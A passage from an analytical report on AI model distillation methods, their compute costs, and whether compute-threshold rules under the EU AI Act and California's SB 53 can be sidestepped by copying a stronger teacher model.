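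The counts are weak evidence of how much ability was transferred. Anthropic says that labs also used Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers against a rubric. A student trained this way learns from its own graded attempts instead of copying Claude's actions. Zhipu openly describes using American models to help choose math and science problems for GLM-5's reinforcement learning. It kept problems that GLM-4.7 rarely solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. Public interfaces usually return only text, which rules out the common form of OPD and leaves cloning, or DAgger with turns written by the teacher.

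The joint advisory lists 18 models that Moonshot allegedly drew on, from GPT-3 to Claude Fable 5, but doesn't estimate how much any of them contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI industry. The advisory also says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 was released in January 2025. These inconsistencies don't refute the general accusation, but they make the advisory a poor guide to which teacher models influenced which students.

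The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. Unless the wins over Fable 5 are noise, Kimi K3 also learned something from sources other than its alleged teacher. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its own pretraining, so it would be a strong model without any copying. To measure what copying added, Moonshot would have to train the same base model with and without the disputed data.

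### Transferred ability or a better starting point

These results could mean that imitation transfers long-horizon ability. They could instead mean that imitation teaches the student the format of an agent's session and gives it a decent first policy, which reinforcement learning then makes reliable.

MiMo-V2-Flash is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the second reading. A student that had learned only a format would not have resolved 67.8% of software issues before its own reinforcement learning began, unless pretraining had already taught it nearly everything else. OPD then transferred most of what the coding teacher had gained from 120,000 environments. Even if outcome rewards helped, they are unlikely to have reproduced nearly all of that gain by themselves.

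The argument that distillation gives models a better starting point rests on how their teachers were trained. With few exceptions, reinforcement learning produced the skills that the released models copied, and many of these models received more reinforcement learning during or after distillation. Muse Glimmer's developer describes the benefit of OPD as better results from the reinforcement learning that followed. Cui and colleagues' experiment also supports the argument, since OPD made their student more reliable without teaching it to solve new problems.

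Both readings can be partly right, because they apply to different cases. When teacher and student started as the same model, the student already has the capacity and most of the knowledge it needs to match the teacher, and OPD can pass on a learned skill almost completely. When the teacher is much larger, the student may lack that capacity and knowledge. A cap on training compute would lead to this second case, since a small student would be copying a teacher trained above the cap. Among the six later releases in the table, only Muse Glimmer was trained by having a small student copy a much larger teacher, and its developer still added reinforcement learning at the end.

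## Compute and teacher access under a cap on training compute

A developer that wants to stay under a compute threshold has to fit both the student's pretraining and the copying stage under it. The copying stage uses a tiny fraction of the compute that pretraining does, whether it uses cloning or on-policy distillation (OPD). Access to a teacher may be scarcer than compute, since OPD needs the teacher to be available to query throughout that stage.

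### What the transfer costs

In its math experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used about 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations for the on-policy distillation stage, half of them for the teacher's scoring. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is about 60,000 times higher. Including the behavior cloning that came first, the whole transfer took about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or about 1/7,000 of the threshold.

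The student's pretraining takes far more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation for training compute:

$$C \approx 6PD.$$

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Assuming Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter student on 36 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than 1,000 times as many as the transfer. With a third as many tokens, it would still have taken 400 times as many operations as the transfer.

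A cap therefore works almost entirely by limiting the student's pretraining, and a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations still allows a fairly strong student. That is enough compute to train a model with 46 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token can be much larger. Pretraining a model like MiMo-V2-Flash, which uses 15 billion of its 309 billion parameters for each token, on 36 trillion tokens would take about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

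### The same estimate for agents

Agents work through long histories over many turns, so copying one might be expected to cost much more. A rough formula is

$$C \approx a\,N L\,\big[(2+6E)\,P_{\text{student}} + 2\,P_{\text{teacher}}\big].$$

N is the number of sessions, L the number of tokens per session and E the number of training passes over each session. The P terms are the numbers of parameters each model uses per token. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. The factor a allows for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute in long sessions.

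Li and colleagues trained their coding agents on up to 2,560 sessions, each with at most 64,000 tokens, and went through every batch three times. Their larger student had 8 billion parameters, and the teacher used about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. If every session had reached the limit and attention had doubled the compute, training would have taken about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. That is a third of the compute used in the math run's OPD stage, because the agent's sessions contained much less text.

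This assumes that both models store their intermediate results between turns. If they instead reprocessed the whole history at each of 100 turns, the total would rise to about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

GPU time provides a separate check on training compute. Hou and colleagues' online OPD run took 7.5 hours on 32 GPUs. The European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100, a common AI chip. If the GPUs were H100s running at that peak throughout, the run used about 8.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

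A serious attempt to copy a frontier agent would be larger. Suppose a developer collects a million sessions of 200,000 tokens each and trains on them once. The student uses 15 billion parameters per token, the teacher uses 100 billion, and attention multiplies the compute by four.

| Training | Operations | How many times below 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| OPD on math, Thinking Machines Lab | 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 60,000 |
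| Same, with the cloning before it | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 7,000 |
| DAgger on software repair, Li and colleagues (estimate) | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 180,000 |
| Online OPD on software repair, Hou and colleagues (from GPU time) | 8.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 12,000 |
| Imagined run with a million long sessions | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 40 |
| Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter student | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 |

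Even the hypothetical run would use only about 8% as much compute as its student's pretraining. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but it would have to be 40 times too low for the transfer alone to reach the EU threshold.

Live environments take extra work and time that the formula leaves out. Someone has to build the tasks, and the GPUs may sit idle while tests run. A limit on training operations hardly affects this overhead, because it is mostly engineering work, waiting and CPU time.

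### What the EU and California count

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 forbids training above a certain size. Both use compute as a trigger for extra duties.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The EU also uses a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup>, to help determine whether a model is general-purpose. The 8-billion-parameter student's training compute would fall between the two figures, so its provider would normally face only the lighter duties, such as documentation.

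The European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities, with some exceptions. For a distilled student, the main rules are:

- Pretraining and fine-tuning count. If the student starts from an existing model's weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too.
- Running a model to generate private training data counts, including any data the developer later discards.
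- Training the teacher does not count, even if the teacher is a version of the same model.

The guidelines don't mention the teacher's scoring during OPD, but it seems to count under the general rule. Including it changes the total only slightly, because scoring takes little compute. The exception for the teacher's training matters much more. It appears to cover MiMo-V2-Flash's specialist teachers, so Xiaomi could leave the compute used for their reinforcement learning out of the final model's total.

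The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the act. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute. A distilled student that matched the most advanced models could therefore still face the stricter duties, but only after someone noticed how capable it was.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. According to the National Law Review, the law applies to anyone who has trained such a model or started to. If the total covers only work on the student, the law does not apply to a student below 10<sup>26</sup>,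 however large its teacher was.

Even some frontier models stay below California's threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN reports that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the strongest models may have used more.

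According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs since June 2026. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Such improvements would make a student trained under a fixed cap stronger each year, even without a teacher.

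Kaplan also discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Such a limit would account for better algorithms, but it would miss anything the student learned from a teacher after pretraining.

### What each method needs from the teacher

To clone a teacher, a developer needs only a collection of the teacher's sessions. Once the developer has them, the teacher's owner can't stop the training by closing an account. Anyone who has the sessions can also share them, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that developers often publish such datasets.

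DAgger needs the teacher's next action in states the student has reached, so the developer must query the teacher in every round. Li and colleagues requested a teacher turn at every step of every session, or at most 256,000 requests. That maximum is more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, but about 2% of the number it attributed to MiniMax.

Standard OPD needs the teacher's log-probability for every token the student wrote. A text-only interface doesn't provide these, and neither does one that returns log-probabilities only for the teacher's own answers. A developer can get them from any open-weight model by running it on their own hardware.

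| Method | What the teacher provides | When | Is a text interface enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Complete sessions | Before training | Yes |
| DAgger | Its next turn after the student's history | Every round | Yes |
| Standard OPD | Log-probabilities of the student's tokens | Throughout training | No |
| Generative Adversarial Distillation | Answers to the training prompts | Before training | Yes |

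The last method in the table is an attempt to do on-policy training with text alone. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye and colleagues, 2025), a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Its score is the student's reward, so the student learns to write answers more like the teacher's. *SODA* (2026) explains that both networks first need a warm-up stage, in which the student clones the teacher's answers. The developer can reuse the same stored answers throughout training, according to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026). Another method, OVD, has the teacher score the student's attempts in words, which takes many more requests.

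Ye and colleagues found that their method consistently beat cloning. A 14-billion-parameter student trained with it scored about as well as its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat answers. But Gudibande and colleagues showed in 2023, using imitation models, that chat ratings are a weak test of ability. The comparison with cloning also doesn't show how the method would perform against on-policy distillation that uses the teacher's log-probabilities.

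The method may be less useful for long tasks. The discriminator can probably detect that a session has gone wrong, but it learns from the teacher's answers to the original prompts, so it has no examples of how the teacher would recover from the student's mistakes.

### Whether cheap transfer weakens a cap

OPD arguably weakens a cap because a developer can pretrain a student below the threshold, then use a tiny amount of additional compute to copy skills that took far more compute to create. The student stays below the threshold if the rules don't count the teacher's training.

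But cloning also takes little enough compute to fit under the cap. In Thinking Machines Lab's comparison, the extra cloning needed to match OPD would have taken about 4.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, 2,000 times below the EU threshold. OPD would save a developer money, but the student would fit under the cap with either method.

On-policy distillation (OPD) weakens a cap more than cloning does only if it transfers ability that cloning can't. In the agent experiments on software and research tasks, plain OPD closed somewhat more of the gap to a larger teacher than cloning did, but most of the gap remained. OPD did much better on household chores, so a cap would do less to keep simple, repetitive skills out of small models.

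A stronger teacher can't fully make up for a weaker student. Song and Zheng describe experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which students learned from a teacher's predictions during pretraining. With the student's size and training data held fixed, stronger teachers improved the student up to a point, then made it worse. OPD may behave differently because its training text changes as the student learns. Still, the result fits the diagnostic studies, in which students often learned little from much larger teachers.

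How much copying matters also depends on what the cap is for. If the cap is meant to keep existing abilities from spreading, copying is a direct way around it. If it is meant to stop anyone from building a more capable model than those that exist, copying is a limited threat, because imitation alone rarely takes a student past its teacher. However, a good copy still gives a developer a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which can go beyond the teacher.

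### The teacher as a point of oversight

The need for a live teacher could also help regulators. A company that offers a closed model can block standard OPD by refusing to score outside text. DAgger is harder to block, but the company may be able to detect it, because the requests would contain long histories full of another model's actions and would arrive in waves as the developer retrained the student. Cloning requests can look like ordinary use, and once the developer has collected the responses, cutting off access no longer stops the training.

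This control has a large gap because it doesn't cover open-weight teachers. Li and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab both used teachers whose weights anyone can download, so no outside company had to handle their requests or could see the training. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. If a government banned large new training runs, developers could still use any previously released open-weight model as a teacher.

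Controlling access to closed teachers therefore helps only to the extent that they are better than open ones. The best open-weight models are some months behind overall, and on one difficult security test GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could also train a large open-weight model to imitate a closed model's sessions, then use it as the teacher for OPD. Some ability would be lost at each step, but the developer would need the closed model only once.

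Developers that own their teachers create another gap. Meta, for example, doesn't need anyone's permission to use Muse Spark to teach Muse Glimmer. A regulator would have to inspect the developer's records. OPD should make this easier than cloning does, since the teacher must process the student's text at every update, but only if the law requires developers to keep records of that processing.

Regulators could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. This would formally account for the teacher's contribution, but it would treat a tiny model taught by a frontier model to summarize emails like the frontier model. It would also be hard to apply when a student learned from public text written by several models. A more practical rule might require developers to disclose their teacher models and to test any student whose teacher was above the compute threshold. Regulators would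 then have a reason to examine a small student's abilities even if its own training compute was below the threshold.
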